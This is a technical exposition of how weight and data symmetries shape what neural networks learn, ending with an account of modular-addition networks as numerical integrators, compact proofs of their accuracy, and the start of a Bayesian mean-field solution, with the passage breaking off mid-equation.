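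With noisy training, weight symmetries can influence which function the network learns. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) studies Bayesian training in the limit of very weak weight decay. Among functions with the same loss, those that more combinations of weights can produce become more likely. For f(x) = uvx, where u and v are single weights, this effect doesn't favour any value of the product uv over another. When u and v are square matrices, it favours low-rank products, and in ReLU networks it favours inactive neurons. For some losses, nearly all the probability goes to ReLU networks whose output vanishes.

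### From a list of neurons to a distribution

A numbered list of neurons contains information that the function doesn't use, namely the order. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, showed what remains by expanding the squared error. Write θ_i for all the weights of neuron i and g(x; θ_i) for its contribution, and let the output be the average of the N contributions. The expected error is then

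E[y²] − (2/N) Σ_i E[y g(x; θ_i)] + (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j E[g(x; θ_i) g(x; θ_j)]

The middle term lowers the error when neurons correlate with the label, and the last term raises it when they duplicate one another. Both sums treat all neurons alike, so the error depends only on how the neurons are distributed. *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (2023) points out that this holds at any width, because even a finite set of N neurons forms a distribution, with probability 1/N at each of N points.

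Infinite width has an extra advantage when the data have a continuous symmetry. If every rotation of the inputs leaves the task unchanged, a continuous distribution of neurons can also be unchanged by every rotation, whereas a finite set cannot unless all its weights are zero. Mei and colleagues used this to analyse a network trained to distinguish two Gaussian clouds with the same centre and different widths. The distribution of input weight vectors stays the same in all directions, so only their lengths matter, and an equation in 40 dimensions reduces to one dimension. The solution of the reduced equation matched the histogram of lengths in a trained network with 800 neurons.

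### Why a symmetric start stays symmetric

Let T be a rotation, a reflection or any other linear map that preserves lengths and angles. Suppose that x and Tx are equally likely inputs with the same label, and that random initialisation is equally likely to produce a neuron with input weights w or Tw. Then the distribution of neurons keeps this symmetry throughout training. A Gaussian initialisation with equal variances meets the condition on the weights for every T.

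To see why, start with the output. T preserves dot products, so a neuron with weights Tw has the same activation on Tx as a neuron with weights w has on x. Since both neurons are equally common, f(Tx) = f(x), and the remaining error e(x) = y − f(x) is also the same for x and Tx. Up to a constant factor, gradient descent on the squared error moves the input weights of a neuron with

v(w) = a E[e(x) φ′(w·x) x]

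where E is the average over the data and φ′ is the slope of φ. For the partner neuron with weights Tw, we can rename the input x as Tz, because z has the same distribution as x:

v(Tw) = a E[e(Tz) φ′(Tw·Tz) Tz] = T · a E[e(z) φ′(w·z) z] = T v(w)

The partner's update is the same, transformed by T, and the output weights of both neurons change equally. The neurons are still partners after the step, so the same argument applies to the next step.

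Hajjar and Chizat proved this for infinitely wide networks in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* (2022). They also covered transformations that reverse the sign of the label, for which the distribution stays the same when T acts on the input weights and the output weight changes sign. At finite width both results are only approximate, because random initialization doesn't give every neuron an exact symmetric counterpart.

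The argument can also show that a network will fail. If the target is odd, meaning f(−x) = −f(x), the trained network is also odd. The output of a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added before φ) is then linear, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z. On inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the best linear approximation to x₁·x₂·x₃ is zero, so such a network learns nothing about this product.

Symmetric data constrain a single small network much less. In *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) looked for quantities that stay constant during training only because the data are symmetric. They proved that no such quantities exist for almost every starting point when the symmetry group is finite and the loss belongs to a class that includes the logistic loss. Such quantities can exist with the squared error, for example in linear and polynomial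 networks.

Data augmentation applies random transformations from the symmetry group to the training examples. If many networks are trained this way and the distribution of their random initial weights is symmetric, their average output has the symmetry throughout training, but *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cautions that this reveals little about any single network. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar result for approximate Bayesian training, which also concerns a distribution over whole networks. A single network is enough if it is very wide, because its neurons then take the place of the many networks.

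### Neurons for the product x₁·x₂

A small example is XOR, the parity of two inputs, which can be written as the target y = x₁·x₂ with each input equal to 1 or −1. Swapping the inputs or reversing both their signs leaves the product unchanged. The distribution of trained neurons therefore gives equal probability to the input weights (w₁, w₂), (−w₁, −w₂), (w₂, w₁) and (−w₂, −w₁). Reversing the sign of only one input reverses the label, so the distribution also stays the same when one input weight and the output weight both change sign.

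Four ReLU neurons are enough to compute the product:

| Input weights | Output weight | Activation on (1, 1) | on (−1, −1) | on (1, −1) | on (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Network output | | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same label, but the neuron with weights (1, 1) is active on only one of them. This neuron alone breaks the sign-flip symmetry, and the neuron with weights (−1, −1) restores it by breaking it in the opposite way. Swapping the two input coordinates exchanges the two neurons with negative output weights and leaves the other two unchanged.

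Any neuron that responds to the inputs breaks the sign-flip symmetry, because a neuron that stays the same under the flip must have w = −w, which means that w = 0. The distribution of neurons still keeps the symmetry. The same happens in modular addition, where each neuron has one frequency and one phase angle, and only the population as a whole has the symmetry of the clock face.

Trained networks learn these four directions. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that when the input has d entries and only two matter, ordinary training on small random batches learns their product from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. A large group of neurons first forms for each of the four directions, and training then balances the groups. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023) finds that neurons also align with the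 four directions when the inputs form noisy clusters.

A narrow network may miss a direction by chance. When training starts from very small weights, a neuron can move to a given direction only if its output weight has the right sign and its input weights start in the right half of the space, which happens with a probability of about 1/4. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) uses this to show that N neurons cover all four directions with a probability of at least about 1 − 4(3/4)^N, which is 77% for 10 neurons and 98.7% for 20.

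### Weakly and strongly invariant distributions

*Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Maass Martínez and Fontbona, 2024) distinguishes two ways a distribution of neurons can be symmetric. A distribution is weakly invariant if the group's transformations leave it unchanged as a whole, and strongly invariant if they leave every neuron in it unchanged. The four neurons for x₁·x₂ are weakly invariant under the sign flip. Strong invariance under the same flip would require w = 0 for every neuron, so the output would be the same for all inputs.

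Weak invariance is enough to make the network's function symmetric, and on symmetric data, requiring it does not reduce accuracy. Transforming all the neurons of a distribution by a symmetry gives an equally good distribution. Averaging all the transformed versions gives a weakly invariant distribution, and because the loss is convex, this average is at least as good as the original. Requiring strong invariance can raise the lowest achievable error, as Maass Martínez and Fontbona prove with a counterexample.

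They used the distinction to compare three methods for exploiting a known symmetry. The first is data augmentation. The second is feature averaging, which runs the network on every transformed version of an input and averages the results. The third is to use an equivariant architecture, which allows only weights that the group leaves unchanged, so the distribution of weights is strongly invariant. If the network is infinitely wide and the initial distribution is weakly invariant, data augmentation and feature averaging change the distribution in exactly the same way throughout training. If the data are already symmetric, training without either method also gives the same result, so neither offers any advantage. The proofs assume that each training step uses a fresh example and that the activation function is bounded and differentiable, which excludes the ReLU.

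Maass Martínez and Fontbona also proved that on symmetric data, an infinitely wide network that starts out strongly invariant stays that way, even though training could change all its weights. Any noise in training must also satisfy the restriction. They call the result remarkable, but the formula for v(w) suggests a reason. If Tw = w, then v(w) = v(Tw) = T v(w), so the neuron's movement is also unchanged by T and cannot break the symmetry. The formula averages over all the data, whereas a real training step uses a random example that need not be symmetric. In the infinite-width limit, the steps also become very small and this randomness averages out.

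Experiments tested this with a group that swaps two coordinates. A fixed "teacher" network with five neurons supplied the labels, and "student" networks with 5 to 5,000 neurons learned to imitate it, with ten runs for each setting. When the teacher was weakly invariant and the students started out strongly invariant, wide students stayed close to strong invariance under ordinary training, while narrow ones drifted away. When the teacher lacked the symmetry, the students lost strong invariance at once. Among students that started out weakly invariant, wider ones ended up more symmetric, and the training methods gave more similar results as width increased. These results agree with the theory, but the experiments covered only two-dimensional inputs and a group with two elements.

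### A symmetrised network of finite width

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, get the same kind of simplification without taking the width to infinity. Their target depends on r of the d inputs:

f*(x) = φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_r)

The inputs are Gaussian and φ is an even function such as the absolute value. Reversing the sign of any input or reordering the d − r irrelevant inputs leaves the target unchanged.

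They take a network with N neurons and add a copy of every neuron for each transformation in this group. The enlarged network is finite and exactly symmetric, and it stays so when trained on the whole data distribution. Every neuron with input weights w_i and w_j has a copy with −w_i and w_j, so the average of w_i·w_j is zero for i ≠ j. The table of these averages could have 5,050 separate entries for d = 100, but the symmetry makes all the off-diagonal ones zero. The diagonal entries are equal for all the irrelevant inputs and nearly equal for the relevant ones, so two numbers describe the table well.

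Zhou and colleagues used these equations to follow the training in detail. The network first fits the average value of the target. Its weights then shift from the irrelevant inputs to the relevant ones. Finally, some neurons align with one relevant input each and come to dominate the rest. Swapping the relevant inputs leaves the target unchanged. A neuron that aligns with only one of them also breaks this symmetry, but together the neurons cover all r relevant inputs.

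To apply the results to the original network, they split its error exactly into the error of the symmetrised network plus the average squared difference between the two networks. Each original neuron has a counterpart in the symmetrised network with the same starting weights, so the two networks can be compared neuron by neuron. This is harder with an infinitely wide network, because it contains neurons that start out better aligned than any in the finite network and learn faster.

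Zhou and colleagues conclude that the simplification comes from symmetry, not infinite width. This is convincing for the equations themselves, because the averages vanish exactly in a finite network. However, the symmetrised network is only a device for proofs. For their example run, with d = 100, r = 20 and 250 neurons, it would have about 10¹⁵¹ neurons. Width still matters because it keeps the real network close to the symmetrised one. The theorem requires at least d³ neurons, a million in this case, and a small change to gradient descent during a short part of training. The run with 250 neurons and ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages, so these requirements are probably needed only for the proof.

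### What the function fixes and what it leaves free

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, using the kernel of a hidden layer, a table of how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. Weight symmetries can change this table. In the four-neuron network for x₁·x₂, every input activates a different neuron, so any two different inputs have similarity 0. Adding a fifth neuron with input weights (10, 0) and output weight 0 leaves the function unchanged, but it gives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have opposite labels, a similarity of 10 × 10 = 100.

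In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how much the hidden activations of a network with one hidden layer can change while its function stays the same. The weight symmetries they list all add, duplicate or rescale features in the activations, or undo these changes. Wider networks allow more of these changes. When the inputs have many more dimensions than there are test inputs, one can usually keep a ReLU network's function fixed while bringing the correlation between its table and almost any other table as close to 1 or −1 as desired. For ten test inputs, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) had already shown that the hidden layer of a linear network can change continuously while the output stays fixed.

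The function does determine some properties. A ReLU neuron bends the output along the line where its activation switches on, or along a plane or hyperplane when there are more inputs. If the function bends along such a boundary, at least one neuron must produce the bend, and the function also determines the bend's total strength. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that when two models behave identically, an invertible linear map plus a constant shift turns one model's final hidden-layer activations into the other's. The proof assumes that no part of the layer is redundant, which rules out idle neurons like the fifth one above. Under this assumption, linear probes (linear functions fitted to the activations) can read the same information from both models' final hidden layers, but distances and angles between activations may differ.

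The function a network computes can sometimes determine even its individual weights. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) find that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons per hidden layer has a region of weight space where the function determines all the weights up to reordering and rescaling. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not to trained networks. They also construct networks from which one can't remove a neuron, but whose weights can still vary continuously in ways other than rescaling without changing the function.

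Weight decay can remove much of this freedom. If a ReLU neuron's product |w|·|a| must equal s, the penalty |w|² + |a|² is smallest when both lengths are √s. The neuron's contribution to the similarity table is then proportional to |w|² = s, its strength in the function. Theiss and colleagues show that the equivalent networks with the smallest total squared weights have no idle neurons and weight each feature by its contribution to the function. Under further conditions, which their XOR networks satisfy, these networks all have the same similarity table, whatever their width. Comparisons of hidden layers are therefore more trustworthy when training has brought the weights close to this minimum.

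*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) explains that if the function determines the weights in this sense, data symmetries must also appear in the hidden layers. Transforming the inputs has the same effect as changing the first layer's weights. If the transformation leaves the function unchanged, the new weights can differ from the old ones only by a weight symmetry. In the network for x₁·x₂, for example, reversing the signs of both inputs has the same effect as swapping the neurons in each opposite pair.

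## Reading a trained layer as a numerical integral

In a network for modular addition, a population of neurons whose phase angles fill the circle nearly has the symmetry of the clock face, though no single neuron does. Yip and colleagues used this population to explain the hidden layer, because its neurons together approximate an integral that has a short exact formula.

### The weights as waves

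Yip and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with P = 59 and 512 hidden ReLU neurons. Attention was held constant at 1/2, as in the networks where Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm. Training used 80% of the 3,481 pairs and ran for 10,000 passes, after which the networks answered every pair correctly. Yip and colleagues studied one network in detail, whose key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22 turns around the ring.

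Nearly all of the output in these networks comes through the hidden layer. Two lists of 59 numbers therefore describe a neuron well. One contains the neuron's input for each value of a or b, and the other contains the amount that the neuron adds to the logit of each answer c when it is active. A Fourier transform splits each list into waves. We can write a wave of frequency k as a mixture of a cosine and a sine, or as one shifted cosine:

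p cos(kx) + q sin(kx) = r cos(kx + φ), with r = √(p² + q²)

Both forms contain the same information, but the amplitude r and the phase angle φ make the relation between a neuron's input and output much easier to see.

For most neurons, a single key frequency accounted for over 96% of the variance in the input and over 98% in the output weights. The input and output frequencies almost always matched, so Yip and colleagues could sort the neurons into four groups, one for each key frequency. Within a group, a neuron with input phase angle φ had an output phase angle very close to 2φ.

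The doubling fits the symmetry of the task. Moving both a and b forward by one place adds k to a neuron's input phase angle. The right answer then moves forward by two places, which adds 2k to the output phase angle. A neuron with angles φ and 2φ therefore becomes one with angles φ + k and 2(φ + k), so its output angle is still twice its input angle.

For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phase angles had a mean of 0.054 radians, which corresponds to about 116 neurons around the circle, and a standard deviation of 0.049. Angles placed independently at random would have gaps with a standard deviation about equal to the mean, so these angles cover the circle roughly evenly but are not equally spaced. He and colleagues found the same doubling in their two-layer network with P = 23. Within a frequency group, the averages of the cosine and sine of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ were all close to zero,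 as they would be for angles that favour no part of the circle.

### From the sum to the integral

Consider one neuron of frequency k, and leave out its amplitudes for the moment. Its input is the average of two waves:

½[cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ)] = cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(s + φ), with s = k(a+b)/2

The factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron in the group. Suppose that it is positive. A positive factor passes through the ReLU unchanged, so we can take it out of the sum. The group's contribution to the logit of answer c is then

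|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · Σ_i w_i ReLU[cos(s + φ_i)] cos(kc + 2φ_i)

where w_i is the product of the neuron's input and output amplitudes. If the phase angles fill the circle, the sum is approximately proportional to an integral over all angles from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c))

To derive this identity, measure the angle from the peak of the neurons' activity by setting θ = s + φ. Since 2s = k(a+b), the output wave becomes cos(2θ − D), with D = k(a+b−c). The integral still covers one full turn, and it does not matter where the turn starts. Expanding the cosine of the difference gives

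cos(D) · ∫ ReLU[cos θ] cos(2θ) dθ + sin(D) · ∫ ReLU[cos θ] sin(2θ) dθ

The second integral is zero, because ReLU[cos θ] has the same value at θ and −θ while sin(2θ) changes sign. In the first, the ReLU is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, so what remains is

∫ cos θ cos(2θ) dθ = ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos 3θ) dθ = ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3

If cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the ReLU receives −cos(s + φ), which equals cos(s + φ + π). Adding π to φ adds 2π to the angle of the output wave, which leaves the wave unchanged, so the integral has the same value.

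The inputs contain only half of the angle k(a+b), and the layer doubles it because the output phase angles are 2φ. Multiplying the integral by |cos(k(a−b)/2)| gives the pizza logits.

A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it adds up rectangles instead of computing the exact area. Each of N evenly spaced neurons stands for a slice of the circle of width 2π/N. For the correct answer, D = 0 and the height of a neuron's rectangle is ReLU[cos θ] cos(2θ). If one neuron sits exactly at the peak, the heights for 16 neurons are:

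| Angle from the peak | Activation | Output weight | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22.5° on either side | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| 45° on either side | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 67.5° on either side | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.271 |
| 90° or more | 0 | varies | 0 |

The heights add up to 1.765, and multiplying this sum by 2π/16 gives 0.693. With eight neurons, only the one at the peak contributes, and the result is 2π/8 = 0.785. With 32 neurons, the result is 0.673. The exact value is 0.667.

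The result also depends on where the neurons' angles lie relative to the peak. If the peak falls halfway between two of the eight angles, the result is 0.601 instead of 0.785. The peak moves when a + b changes, so a layer with few neurons has a different error for each sum.

The table also shows why these neurons are hard to understand one at a time. The neurons at 67.5° lower the score of the correct answer, but removing them would make the total a less accurate approximation of a cosine. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024) presented an earlier version of the result as evidence against the view that neurons are on–off switches that test for features. In this layer, many neurons together produce a continuous quantity.

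### Which part of the ReLU does the work

The ReLU is the sum of a linear half and an absolute-value half:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

The linear half contributes nothing to the integral. As φ goes around the circle, cos(s + φ) completes one cycle and cos(kc + 2φ) completes two, so their product averages to zero. The full 2/3 therefore comes from the absolute-value half.

He and colleagues tested this in their own network by replacing the ReLU after training, without changing any weights. With the absolute value or the square, the network still answered every pair correctly. With z or z³, which have no part that stays the same when z changes sign, accuracy fell to 4.1% and 3.6%. Random guessing would give 4.3%.

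The square also needs fewer neurons. When He and colleagues multiplied out one neuron's contribution with the activation z², they obtained the useful term cos(k(a+b−c)) and two unwanted terms, one in 2φ and one in 4φ. The unwanted terms cancel if the cosines and sines of 2φ and 4φ average to zero over the group of neurons. Three neurons of equal strength at φ = 0°, 60° and 120° are enough. The ReLU has a corner at zero, which adds waves of ever higher frequency, so a finite number of ReLU neurons generally leaves some error.

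### Compact proofs as a measure of understanding

A curve that looks like the right integral may still leave out something important, so Yip and colleagues tested their explanation using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that understanding a network should let us prove a guarantee about its performance with less work than running it on every input.

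Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy, and a mathematical argument that this bound is valid for any weights. The length of the proof is the number of operations the program performs. At one extreme, the program runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. At the other, it always returns 0%, a valid but uninformative bound for every network. A good explanation should allow a short proof whose bound is close to the true accuracy.

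Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have an attention step but no hidden layer of neurons. They pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copy the number that receives the most attention. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

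| Proof | Operations, roughly | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained numbers, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also simplify the attention and output calculations | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the free numbers that would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer.

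The proof must allow for the worst effect that any difference between the explanation and the network could have. For example, some of the proofs replace a 64 × 64 table of attention scores with a much simpler one in which only the size of a number matters. These proofs must allow for the real table's small deviations from that pattern. For the same kind of proof, networks with smaller deviations had tighter bounds, so the bound is a measure of how faithful an explanation is.

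An explanation can still be correct when its bound is loose. Small deviations in several matrices may cancel in practice, but a proof can use this only if someone understands why they cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They consider this the main obstacle to short proofs about larger networks.

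The method can still distinguish between explanations that all seem plausible. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. Earlier researchers had proposed two different algorithms to explain how networks do this. The program Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote can use an explanation to compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy, but it doesn't assume the explanation is correct, so a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but not make it false. With their own explanation, the program ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

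### Bounding the error for every input

Checking the hidden layer of the modular addition network on every input means evaluating 512 neurons, each with 128 inputs, on 3,481 pairs, which takes about 228 million multiplications. Yip and colleagues wanted a bound on the layer's error that holds for all pairs and can be computed in time linear in the number of parameters. One pass over the 512 × 128 weights plus one step for each pair would take about 69,000 operations.

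They began by sorting the neurons of one frequency by phase angle. They then gave each neuron a rectangle with a width proportional to w_i, scaled the widths so that they add up to 2π, and laid the rectangles side by side around the circle. The height of rectangle i is the value at φ_i of the function

h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| cos(kc + 2φ)

This uses only the absolute-value half of the ReLU. The linear half can be compressed without an integral, because it contributes one term for a plus one for b, and a table can store these terms.

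The slope of h is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a point x inside rectangle i, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2|x − φ_i|. Adding up these differences around the circle gives

error ≤ 2 Σ_i ∫ |x − φ_i| dx, with each integral running over rectangle i

The right-hand side does not contain a, b or c, so one pass over the neurons gives a bound for every input and every answer. A second term, Σ w_i |ψ_i − 2φ_i|, accounts for neurons whose output phase angle ψ_i is not exactly twice their input phase angle φ_i. The w_i are again the scaled widths.

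Yip and colleagues divided the error by 0.85, the average size of the integral. Always predicting zero would give a relative error of 1, so a bound has to be below 1 to be of any use. They also calculated the actual errors by running through all the inputs:

| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

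The bounds are 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors, mainly because the calculation assumes that h is as steep as possible everywhere and that errors never cancel. The curve is actually flat near its peaks and troughs, and a rectangle that is too high on one side of φ_i is often too low on the other. Even for 116 equally spaced angles, where the actual error is only about 0.001, the method would give a bound of 0.20.

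Uneven spacing makes the bound even looser. Where neurons are crowded, their rectangles are wider than the spacing between their angles, so some rectangles are displaced from the angles they represent. The errors from a crowded stretch next to a sparse one partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the numerical integration.

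The bound depends on separating the two halves of the ReLU. With the same method applied to the whole ReLU, the average size of the integral was only 0.42, and the bound for frequency 12 was 0.55, which is worse than always predicting zero. The bounds for the other three frequencies were still below 0.42.

These figures cover only one part of the layer, so they do not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network. A full guarantee would also have to cover the linear half of the ReLU, the bias terms, the smaller waves in each neuron's weights and the connections that bypass the hidden layer, which Yip and colleagues leave to future work. The small actual errors are better evidence than the bounds that the neurons approximate the integral. The bounds also show that the formula can replace some of the work of checking every input, which a list of 512 neurons cannot do.

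### How secondary frequencies help the pizza

The integral predicts pizza logits, which are weak when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. Yip and colleagues fitted the pizza and clock formulas to the network's actual logits. The pizza formula explained 86% of the variance, but the clock formula, which doesn't depend on a − b, explained 98%, which is surprising for a network with constant attention.

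They then calculated the logits using only the absolute-value half of the ReLU. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%. The absolute-value half therefore computes the pizza formula, as the integral predicts, and the linear half changes the result.

The linear half has an effect because each neuron's input weights also contain a smaller wave, usually at twice the main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12 have a secondary frequency of 24. For neurons of frequency 22 it is 44, which on a ring of 59 places gives the same cosine as 15. The phase angle of the smaller wave is about 2φ + π, so averaging it over the two inputs gives

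½[cos(2ka + 2φ + π) + cos(2kb + 2φ + π)] = −cos(k(a−b)) cos(k(a+b) + 2φ)

The angle 2φ now appears both in this input and in the output wave cos(kc + 2φ), so their product no longer averages to zero. Integrating over φ, the linear half of the ReLU contributes

−(π/2) cos(k(a−b)) cos(k(a+b−c))

multiplied by the strength of the smaller wave. When a and b are opposite each other, k(a−b) is 180° and the contribution supports the correct answer. When a and b are equal, it reduces a score that was already high.

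To see the effect, suppose that the secondary term is at most 0.3 times as large as the pizza term. The factors in front of cos(k(a+b−c)) are then:

| Angle between a and b | Pizza term | Secondary term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The total varies much less than the pizza term, so the logits look more like those of the clock. The pizza formula probably fitted so well when Zhong and colleagues tested it because they first cut the network down to a single circle, which would remove the secondary wave if that wave's circle lies in other directions of the embedding.

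The finding supports Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' view that the clock and the pizza are not separate algorithms. A network can do the pizza calculation and still produce clock-like logits, so one cannot tell from the logits alone how the hidden layer works. But Yip and colleagues studied only networks with constant attention, and their result does not show that every network with clock-like logits uses a secondary wave.

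Having several key frequencies also offsets the weakness. He et al. calculated how much of it remains when all frequencies are present at equal strength and the activation function is the square. The logits have a peak at the correct answer a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 10 + 3 with P = 23, the logits for 20 and 6 are therefore raised, but the network still answers correctly because the logit for 13 is clearly the highest.

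### The check on 151 networks

To find out how common the mechanism is, Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with the same settings but different random initial weights and different splits into training and test pairs. Most had three to five key frequencies.

In 100 of the 151 networks, the main input and output frequencies matched in every neuron, excluding neurons whose largest component was a constant. In another 27, the frequencies differed in fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons, and the remaining 24 had more mismatches. The closer checks covered only the 100 networks without a mismatch, so the explanation has weaker support in the other 51.

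In 78 of the 100 networks, the output phase angle closely matched twice the input phase angle, with R² above 0.9 for every key frequency. Yip and colleagues counted the angles as roughly uniform if the mean gap was larger than the standard deviation of the gaps, and only 54 networks met this criterion. The criterion is strict. Independent random angles would have a mean gap about equal to the standard deviation, so a network that fails may still have neurons all around the circle.

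The errors of the integral are a more direct test. The 100 networks had 358 key frequencies, and for 295 of them (82%) every measured error was below 0.1. In these cases, the median error bound before dividing by the size of the integral was 0.40, or 47% of the integral's average size of 0.85. The bound was below 0.85 in 99% of them. The secondary wave was also common. About 84% of neurons had their second-largest component at twice the main frequency.

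The integral therefore describes many but not all networks trained this way. The paper gives no other mechanism for the networks that did not fit.

### What another network would need

Yip and colleagues list three conditions for treating a layer as an integral. A single number, such as the phase angle, must put the neurons in order, at least locally. Each neuron's weight must be roughly proportional to the distance between its two neighbours in this order, so that its rectangle has the right width. Neighbouring neurons must make almost the same contribution to the output on every input. Someone also has to find a formula for the integral, or at least an efficient way to evaluate it.

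In modular addition, the ordering worked because the input splits into a + b, which determines the answer, and a − b, which does not. The a − b part is a common factor that passes through the ReLU, and the phase angle then shifts the a + b part. Inputs in other tasks may not split as cleanly.

Small changes to the architecture can make the integral more complicated. The networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* have separate input weights for a and b, so each neuron has two input phase angles, φ_a and φ_b. The sum over neurons with the same frequency therefore approximates an average over two angles instead of one. The output phase angle is close to φ_a + φ_b, which gives the doubling when φ_a and φ_b are equal. The input weights also form nearly square waves instead of cosines, with most values close to one of two levels.

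The paper proves that idealised networks of this kind reach perfect accuracy as width goes to infinity. With P = 97, random phase angles, square input waves and cosine output waves, their average accuracy was 7% with 16 neurons, 44% with 64, 80% with 128, 98% with 256 and nearly 100% with 512. Cosine input waves gave slightly lower accuracy than square ones at every width with the ReLU activation, but higher accuracy with the squaring activation. This suggests the activation function influences which waveform a network learns.

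Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour-intensive, which is its greatest practical difficulty. They expect it to need automated tools before it is useful in practice. They think it may suit problems that already rely heavily on Fourier transforms, such as signal processing and partial differential equations.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is a step towards automating the proofs. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activations of several layers with one shared list of features. The paper shows how to construct a proof from any crosscoder, so researchers do not have to write a new proof for each network and task. If one feature provides most of a neuron's input, the proof can treat the features separately, but the error grows when several features act on the same neuron.

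In a language model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total input, measured in absolute values. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the activations almost as well as before. The resulting bounds are informative for a single hidden layer, but the errors are still too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model.

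## Solving modular addition under Bayesian training

Yip and colleagues started from trained weights and worked back to a formula for what the weights compute. Rubin and colleagues instead use the symmetries of modular addition to solve the mean-field equations, which lets them predict the distribution of a trained network's weights without training the network. In their solution, what the neurons learn changes abruptly, and they propose that this change explains grokking.

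### The network and its target

The architecture comes from Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, who trained networks with one hidden layer and a squared activation. These networks grokked under plain gradient descent, without noise or weight decay. In the same architecture, the score for answer c is

f_c(a, b) = Σ r_ci [w_i(a) + v_i(b)]², with the sum running over i = 1, …, N

Here w_i(a) is neuron i's weight for the first number, v_i(b) is its weight for the second number, and r_ci is its output weight for answer c. The target is 1 − 1/P for the right answer and −1/P for each wrong one. Rubin and colleagues take P to be prime and train on all P² pairs.

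The analysis assumes mean-field scaling and Bayesian training with the squared error. Göring and colleagues derive the link between noisy training and Bayes' rule by matching the two probability formulas term by term.

The mean-field equations contain one unknown error for every pair and every answer, which makes about 64 million unknowns for P = 401.

### One number for the whole error

For this task, the kernel Q is a table with P² rows and P² columns, one of each for every pair (a, b). Two symmetries of the task simplify Q because they leave it unchanged. Adding s to a and t to b adds s + t to the answer. Multiplying a and b by the same nonzero number q also multiplies the answer by q, because qa + qb = q(a + b).

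The shifts make Q diagonal in the Fourier modes

φ_kl(a, b) = (1/P) exp(2πi(ka + lb)/P)

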